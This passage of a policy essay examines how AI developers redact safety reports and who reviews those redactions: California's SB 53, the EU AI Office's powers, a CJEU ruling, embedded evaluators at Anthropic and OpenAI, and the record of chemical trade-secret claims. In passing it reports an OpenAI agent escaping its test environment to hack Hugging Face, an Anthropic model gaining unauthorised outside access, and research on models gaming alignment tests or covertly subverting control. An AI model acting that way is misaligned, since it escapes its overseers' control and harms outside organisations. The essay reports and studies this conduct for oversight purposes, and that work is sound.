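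Legislators would also have to choose between mandatory and optional review. Optional review saves staff time, but officials would probably concentrate on redactions that look suspicious and miss the unremarkable ones. Mandatory review would cover those too, but an overloaded office might approve them with barely a glance. A compromise would be to review a random sample, so that developers could not predict which redactions they would have to defend. Legislators would also need to decide what happens if the office misses its deadline. If the redaction stands, developers benefit from understaffing, but if it lapses, delay could expose a real trade secret.

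The third choice is who reviews the redactions. An attorney general has investigators and can go to court, but has many other duties and few AI specialists. Hattingh suggests an independent administrative body instead. Such a body would read the full reports of several companies, which neither a developer nor a court normally does, so it would notice if four developers all claimed the same test method as their secret. It would have to word its decisions carefully, though, to avoid telling one company what another is doing.

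A law could also let members of the public request a review, as US law does for hazardous chemicals. This would help readers, who usually have no grounds to sue.

### What developers must show the EU's AI Office

The European Union has gone further than any American state in letting an authority see information that the public can't. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of these models.

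The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, sets out the basic duties. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information about their models to companies that want to build products on them. The article protects trade secrets in disclosures to these companies but has no such exception for the AI Office. Instead, the authorities must keep whatever they receive confidential, including trade secrets. Developers of openly released models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

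Under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

Under Article 91, the Commission may also demand any information beyond the standard documentation that it needs to assess whether a developer complies. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the answers are insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

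*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The trade association CCIA Europe, in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), had called the access in the draft unlimited and "clearly disproportionate". The final regulation kept the long list but requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

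In Europe, a developer can't withhold a test result from the regulator by calling it a trade secret. Margoni and King (2026) name this arrangement in their title, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*.

### What developers may leave out in public

The public gets much less. The details are in the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act.

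The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for models with systemic risk, requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for the AI Office. They only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove "sensitive commercial information" and any text whose publication would undermine their safeguards. They may not have to publish anything for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, ones already assessed.

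This rule is looser than SB 53's because it accepts commercial sensitivity as a reason for redaction and doesn't require developers to describe or justify what they remove. Under the code, a developer could probably leave out the result of the hypothetical sabotage test on the grounds that rivals would quote it to customers. The difference matters less than it might seem, because Europeans can read whatever developers publish for California.

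The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* follows the same pattern for more routine documentation. Its form marks which items are for the authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. The authorities receive their items only if they ask for them. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider whether any of the documentation could be made public.

The training-data summary is the main exception, because the Act itself requires developers to publish it and to make it "sufficiently detailed". The European Commission issued the form for it in July 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, copyright holders will get detailed descriptions of public and private datasets and a list of all large publicly available ones.

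The European template specifies in advance much of what California's AB 2013 leaves vague, so the authority does not have to argue over individual redactions. Templates work best when documents are similar across companies, as dataset descriptions more or less are. They would work less well for risk reports, because each developer designs its own tests.

### The powers in use since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

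According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1.

The EU AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers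 these incidents.

A reader who finds a company's account too thin has to accept it, but a regulator with access, such as the AI Office, could demand a better one. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have published any of the answers or made a developer restore text to a public document.

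Uuk also summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They have a point, since even a complete answer from a developer can be wrong.

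### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Europe's highest court has considered what should happen when a company claims trade secrecy against someone who wants an automated decision explained. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract for 10 euros a month, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

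The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment to CK. The company challenged the order in court because it considered the remaining information a trade secret. It lost in 2019 because it had neither explained the decision nor given sufficient reasons why it couldn't.

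CK still received no further information. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, thought the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court noticed that the company's information showed that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had led the operator to reject her. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what she was entitled to see.

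In February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company claiming trade secrecy against a person's request for access must give the "allegedly protected information" to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, because national law may not decide the result of that weighing in advance.

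CK was not entitled to everything, but the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. A complex formula would not meet that standard, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation, like a careful paraphrase in a safety report, may reveal little that a competitor could use.

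The ruling concerns a person's right to information about a decision that affects her. Readers of a risk report have no such right, so the ruling does not oblige AI developers to show their redactions to anyone. But it is a good model for reviewing redactions because it combines both of Hattingh's ideas: an authority sees the material, and even a genuine trade secret is not automatically exempt from disclosure.

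The facts also support review. CK could see the contradiction because she knew that the operator had turned her down. Readers of a safety report seldom have an outcome to compare with the developer's account.

### Leaks, expertise and delay

The trade groups that lobbied against parts of SB 53 feared that secrets would leak from government. An office that holds several developers' secrets would be a more valuable target than any single developer. But reviewing redactions requires far less material than the EU can demand to evaluate a model. The reviewer needs to see the redacted passages and the evidence for each trade secret claim, but not the model's weights.

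Authorities in other fields routinely handle trade secrets. European competition cases, for example, use "confidentiality rings" to restrict sensitive documents to a small group of people (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The EU's rules for fining AI developers include a similar arrangement for outside lawyers and experts.

The shortage of expertise is a more serious problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They thought the EU could recruit them by paying more and hiring faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done to recruit staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

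Outside experts could supply some of the knowledge the authority lacks, though the European Commission has to check their independence, including any contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months. The authority would also need less expertise if the burden of proof fell on the developer, because finding a flaw in a developer's evidence takes less knowledge than proving that its rivals already know the secret.

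Review can also be slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna. A developer could replace several models in that time. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling will probably raise further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and add to the authorities' workload.

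Review doesn't have to delay publication, because a developer can release the redacted version on schedule and restore any rejected passages later. If the developer appeals, a court would probably keep the disputed text secret until it ruled, so the passages the developer fights hardest to withhold would appear late or never. The greater benefit may be that developers attempt fewer redactions because they would have to defend them.

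### Regulators that see everything and publish nothing

A right to read the full text does not include a power to order its publication. The AI Office could read all of a developer's test results and fine the company, and the public version might stay the same. Article 78 lets authorities issue warnings despite their duty of confidentiality, but a warning would not reveal what the missing passage contained.

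*High-risk AI transparency* (2025) examines this approach, which it calls "qualified transparency", where oversight bodies get information that the public does not. It can make models safer, because a regulator that finds a serious problem can act on it. However, readers cannot tell whether the regulator read a particular passage or was too lenient. The regulator's involvement might even give a weak redaction more credibility than it deserves.

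The implementing regulation comes closer to a power to publish, but only for documents that the European Commission obtains for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Commission can make a company substantiate each secrecy claim, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each passage it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also decide to disclose information that is not secret, or information for which there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure.

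These rules closely resemble Hattingh's proposal, including the public-interest limit. But their main purpose is to let an accused company see the evidence against it while protecting whoever supplied that evidence. They govern what the Commission may reveal from its own files and don't let it order a developer to restore a paragraph in a published risk report.

| Arrangement | Can an authority demand the full text? | Can it make the text available to others? |
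|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No explicit right | No explicit power |
| EU AI Act, ordinary requests | Yes | Generally not, though it may issue warnings |
| EU AI Act, fining proceedings | Yes | Yes, from its own files, if the text is not secret or an overriding interest requires disclosure |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes, as can a court | Yes, to the person affected by the decision |
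| Hattingh's proposals | Yes | Yes, through a revised public document |

Even a regulator with the power to publish might rarely use it. If it orders publication of a real secret, it may face a lawsuit and lose the developer's cooperation, while few people will notice if it lets a bad redaction stand. Legislators could counter this by making the regulator publish a short decision on each redaction it reviews, saying whether it accepted the claim and why. Readers would then learn which developers' claims tend to fail, without the regulator having to reveal any secrets.

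## The case for confidential access by outside evaluators

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's full test results, but it tells the public almost nothing about them. Outside evaluators can't force a developer to show them anything, but if the developer agrees, they can read the full text and publish an opinion on it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the companies' main argument for this approach. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI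 similarly said in September 2026 that outside assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards.

Confidential access can help readers even when a redaction protects a real trade secret. In the hypothetical sabotage test, an evaluator could learn that the developer changes each task after the fortieth step, then tell the public that the test was realistic without revealing the number. Nobody would have to decide whether the number is a trade secret. The developer would also have no takings claim, because it agreed to share the information.

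### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic has given the six-member team company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR has only its agreement with the company and lacks the legal powers of bank examiners.

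Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can require METR to make redactions, which Anthropic says will be narrow. But the company could redact any non-public information from both of the reports METR published about it in November. Anthropic's own restraint therefore seems to limit the redactions more than the contract does.

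Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Readers who learn that outsiders evaluated an Anthropic model therefore also need to know who the outsiders were and what terms they worked under.

METR set out its own conditions for this kind of work in October 2026. It keeps the right to say whether a company made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers can then tell a report with harmless redactions from one whose main evidence is missing. These rights don't cover whether the company had a good reason for a redaction.

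### When Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions

A year earlier, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR a broader task. It shared the full and redacted versions of its pilot report on sabotage and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

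METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria that Anthropic asked METR to apply to the report's redactions. METR had to describe their nature and scope and say whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. It also had to judge whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and say whether any of the missing text was material to its own disagreements with the report.

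METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details about how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. METR agreed that the missing text either could increase misuse or was commercially sensitive, and thought publishing it would plausibly help competitors. It judged the benefit of disclosure to be marginal or negative in each case.

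Some of the redacted text explained how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR had relied on this material, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise it. Anthropic then disclosed in the final version that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4, along with some details about Opus 4.1. Readers still didn't get the estimate itself, but they knew that an outsider had seen it.

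METR did review the redactions, but it applied Anthropic's standard, which is looser than the test for trade secrets because commercial sensitivity can be enough. METR did not report checking whether rivals already knew the details or how well Anthropic guarded them, which a court would want to know. Its approval therefore shows that the redactions were plausible but does not establish that all of them would be lawful under SB 53.

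It was also an easy case, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. If an evaluator found a serious danger, the company would have much more reason to argue about what the evaluator could publish. Still, METR later disagreed with Anthropic about a redaction related to the Opus 4.6 report.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 needed the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Each company gave METR non-public information, and METR wrote a private report for each one. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could release, and METR wrote the public report.

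The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval.

However, any company could leave the project without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers know that four companies took part, but not whether any others dropped out. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave, so a report produced on these terms could make the industry look safer than it is. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

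METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author would make some of these choices. But a company's lawyers have no similar reason to hold back when requesting redactions.

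### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The company announced the first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit before OpenAI fixes it, but it could also keep readers from learning about a problem until after the model's release.

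OpenAI chose four organisations for different jobs. Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

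Apollo has negotiated some useful protections with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

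What employees say is harder to publish. Apollo can't use information from a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a failed safety test. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and without other evidence Apollo would have to leave it out. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

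Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the strictest publication rule. During its six-week pilot, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. OpenAI can also ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it may say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Its complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

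| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about the missing material |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report | Text from Anthropic's own report that it considers risky or commercially sensitive | Whether the redactions are justified, balanced and material |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted redactions that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
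| METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo's pilot with OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements affect its conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot with OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |

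Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

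OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair answer for a pilot, but evaluators can only vouch for material they have seen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers worry the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

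### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. The report cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

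They also feared that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to another. One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. OpenAI's final rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR works with both companies, so it must be able to keep their information separate.

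METR already has detailed precautions against leaks. Its confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, sorts information into six levels and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. They refer to each model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also tells employees not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. These precautions are a good answer to the fear of leaks, but they also prevent METR's staff from informally correcting a misleading public account.

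Another of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. If the most important evidence about a danger is also a valuable secret, the evaluator may be unable to show readers why its conclusion is right, however well it protects the secret.

### Trusted conclusions or open evidence

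In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader argument against relying on evaluators' conclusions. She writes about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape or overpower the people meant to control them. She thinks the science of this risk is too immature for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims.

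Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. Most of the safety claims companies make are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra thinks the most urgent need is much more evidence, and that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

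Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could take part in setting standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

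The first benefit conflicts with trade secrecy. Cotra wants companies to publish their safety methods in enough detail for competitors to reproduce them, but a trade secret claim is strongest when competitors could use the information as soon as they read it. For example, publishing the fortieth step in the invented test might help every developer build better sabotage tests, which is also why the company that discovered it might want to keep it secret.

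Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She cites METR's investigation of the incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. This suggests that an evaluator can publish a lot of evidence about a past incident without publishing everything. Doing so may be harder for a training method that a company still uses.

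Supporters of confidential access can reply that a conclusion is more useful when it answers a precise question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), though not a direct response to Cotra, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. The proposal builds on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. In its pilot with OpenAI, for example, Apollo is testing the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Under OpenAI's own definition, a safety claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. If developers follow that definition, readers will at least know what an evaluator has confirmed.

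Investors similarly rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the company's invoices, partly because auditors follow shared accounting standards. Cotra objects that AI safety doesn't have such standards yet, and that developing them requires open evidence. She seems right on this point. Apollo's approach could become more convincing as the science matures, but evaluators can't speed that up much if they keep most of their evidence private.

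Confidential access works better for questions of fact than for questions of interpretation. An evaluator could reliably confirm that the model in the invented test took the harmful shortcut in 14 of 2,000 runs and that staff read each of those runs, because any competent person with access would give the same answer. But good researchers could disagree about whether the model behaved well in the other runs only because it recognised the test. For a question like that, readers need enough of the method and results to compare different interpretations, not just one evaluator's opinion.

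### Who settles a disagreement over a redaction

Transluce has published the clearest procedure for disputes. It first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't work, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will have the complete findings, so it can judge whether a redaction hides something important. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms don't set a deadline for a decision or require the committee to explain one publicly.

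Anthropic can't veto the report, but its right to require redactions appears to give it the final decision on individual passages. METR can object, and then tell readers that the missing material was important to its findings. That is a real penalty, because readers can then discount a reassuring conclusion that they can't check. But the passage stays out, and a company might prefer some criticism for secrecy to publishing the evidence.

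An evaluator could also refuse to publish a conclusion, or end the work. This threat has become more credible since the companies publicly committed to outside evaluation. Anthropic, for example, says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If a respected evaluator quit over redactions, the company would have to explain why the evaluator left.

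An evaluator that walked out would also lose access it needs for its research, and the company could look for a more accommodating replacement. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Evaluators might gain leverage in 2028, when Illinois begins to require large developers to have independent audits, though each developer will still choose its own auditor.

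A neutral party with the power to decide disputed redactions would help more. The evaluator could identify the redacted passages that matter most and explain why, and a public authority could read them in confidence and rule on them. The authority would then need fewer specialists of its own and could ignore redactions that nobody considers important. None of the current agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI appears to provide for this.

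## How often secrecy claims fail when someone checks them

Supporters of developer control and supporters of public review disagree partly about how often companies claim secrecy for information that doesn't qualify. An office that reviewed these claims would mostly waste its time if nearly all of them were sound, but if many are not, readers lose information for no good reason. Apart from METR, which has commented on some of Anthropic's redactions, almost nobody outside the developers has checked a redaction in an AI document. The record is longer in other fields, where regulators, courts and outside experts have examined secrecy claims about industrial chemicals, drilling fluids, government files and forensic software.

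### Decades of unchecked chemical claims

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 generally requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, uses and expected production volume, and any test data the company has. The company may mark parts of the notice as confidential business information, a broader category that includes trade secrets. For the law's first forty years, the EPA generally had to treat marked information as confidential unless it formally rejected the claim, the company withdrew it, or another law or a court required disclosure.

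The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). About 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained something the company claimed was confidential. That figure is weaker evidence of abuse than it looks, because a single claim is enough for a notice to count, and new chemicals are likely to involve real secrets.

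The EPA challenged about 14 secrecy claims a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all of them. But officials had chosen claims that looked both inappropriate and important, mainly ones covering health and safety studies of chemicals already in use. If they chose well, nearly every challenge would have succeeded even if the thousands of claims they didn't challenge were valid.

A broader EPA study in 1992 had found extensive inappropriate secrecy claims. The agency then planned several remedies, such as having senior executives certify that claims met the legal requirements, but dropped most of them. By 2005 it had no data on how many claims were unwarranted and said it lacked the resources to find out. GAO reported in 2013 that the number was still unknown. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, noted that companies had hidden the identities of about 17,000 of the 85,000 chemicals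 on the national inventory, and that the EPA had no duty to review those claims (EDF (2015)).

The secrecy had kept useful information from state regulators. In a study done with the companies' cooperation, Illinois regulators got access to TSCA data and found the toxicity information useful for deciding which substances local emergency plans should cover. They also found companies that had reported information to the EPA but apparently failed to give it to the state as required.

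Industry representatives told GAO that companies made their claims in good faith, but that some information might no longer need protection years later. They did not object in principle to reasserting claims after a set time.

### What the EPA found once it had to look

In June 2016, Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules to require companies to substantiate most claims when they make them. The EPA must rule within 90 days on every claim to hide the identity of a chemical that is already on the market, and on a representative subset of at least 25 percent of most other claims. A company that loses gets written reasons and, if it made the claim properly, can appeal to a federal district court.

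The EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results (CBI stands for confidential business information). The percentages below are shares of the cases the EPA decided.

| Count published | Approved in full | Approved in part | Denied in full | Withdrawn by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2021 | 882 (56%) | 97 (6%) | 602 (38%) | 430 |
| To October 1, 2024 | 6,333 (62%) | 1,050 (10%) | 2,846 (28%) | 570 |
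| To April 1, 2025 | 6,483 (61%) | 1,168 (11%) | 3,042 (28%) | 573 |

By April 2025, the EPA had rejected all or part of the company's secrecy claim in 39 percent of decided cases. Counting withdrawn cases as failures raises the figure to 42 percent. These are probably the best numbers available on how secrecy claims fare when an authority has to review them, but interpreting them takes care.

The 39 percent figure is a share of cases, not claims, and a case can contain several claims. In August 2021, the EPA also began counting most submissions about several chemicals as several cases. The totals don't give the reasons for denials. A company can lose because its information was never secret or because it didn't properly support a claim that might have been valid, and only the first reason shows that the company claimed too much.

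The rate has also varied widely over time. In the first batch of results, which the EPA published about three and a half years after the reform, EDF counted 667 determinations, of which the EPA had approved 91.3 percent in full and 6.4 percent in part. Roughly a year later, the share of cases approved in full had fallen to 56 percent. Companies seem unlikely to have become so much less honest in a year. The agency may have started with easier cases or become stricter, but an outsider would struggle to tell which.

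The EPA explained its approvals of secrecy claims poorly. Denison, in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, criticised the agency for releasing its first determinations so late. The published list gave the same boilerplate rationale for 608 of the approved claims, and except for chemical identities, it didn't indicate what kind of information the EPA had reviewed. Readers therefore couldn't judge whether any of the approvals was right. If an office reviewed AI redactions in this way, readers would learn little more than the share of claims it approved.

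The EPA has also fallen behind. Congress set a separate deadline of February 2024 for reviewing older claims about the identities of chemicals still in use, and the agency extended it by two years. Because of computer problems, it sent out final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals in 2024. The size of the overall backlog is uncertain because the April 2025 table lists 17,364 cases under review, which conflicts with the other totals. Subtracting the finished cases from the 25,027 that needed review leaves about 7,500, close to the 7,121 that the EPA listed as pending six months earlier.

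The reform's last element is automatic expiry. Most claims lapse after ten years unless the company requests an extension and the EPA approves it, so the first claims made under the new law began to expire in June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*. *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the EPA expects expiry to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027. The number of renewals will be a useful measure of how long commercial secrets last, although a company may also let a claim lapse because it no longer sells the product.

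### Fracking chemicals and the form they are reported on

Oil and gas companies fracture rock by pumping water, sand and chemicals into it at high pressure. People who live near the wells worry about their drinking water, and by 2015 twenty-eight US states required companies to disclose the chemicals. Twenty-three of those states directed companies to FracFocus, an industry-backed online registry where a company can withhold an ingredient by calling it a trade secret.

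Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, analysed 96,449 forms that companies had submitted to the FracFocus registry between March 2011 and April 2015. They found a withholding rate of 16.5 percent on forms filed from 2013 onwards, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*. An earlier EPA analysis of forms from 2011 to 2013 had found 11 percent. Konschnik had expected companies to become more comfortable with disclosure as more states adopted the registry. Hart Energy reported that 70 percent of wells in the EPA's data had at least one unidentified ingredient. This share is much higher than the withholding rate because companies use many chemicals in each well.

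A later study, Underhill et al. (2024), found that companies used 728 million pounds of chemicals designated as trade secrets in 2014 and 2.96 billion pounds in 2022. These totals depend partly on how much companies frack, so the fourfold rise doesn't mean that they became four times as secretive.

None of these studies measured how many claims were false, because nobody had ruled on the claims. A rising rate could mean that companies were abusing the exemption or inventing more new fluids. One clue comes from Konschnik and Dayalu, who found that withholding was more than 75 percent lower on forms where companies listed all the chemicals in a well together, without specifying which commercial product each one came from.

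Companies probably withhold fewer names when they combine all the chemicals in a well into one list because this makes it harder to reconstruct the recipe for each product. If so, most of the withheld names were not secret in themselves, and companies could publish them once the form stopped linking them to products. The companies that chose the combined list may also have been more open to begin with, which would make the form's effect look larger than it was. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi report that the combined format was widely encouraged from 2016 to reduce withholding.

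AI developers could use the same approach. A developer that refuses to say which test used real engineering tasks from its logs might still be willing to list the sources of all its test tasks together. A regulator may prevent more unnecessary redactions by designing a good disclosure form than by disputing each redaction afterwards.

### Who had to justify secrecy in Wyoming

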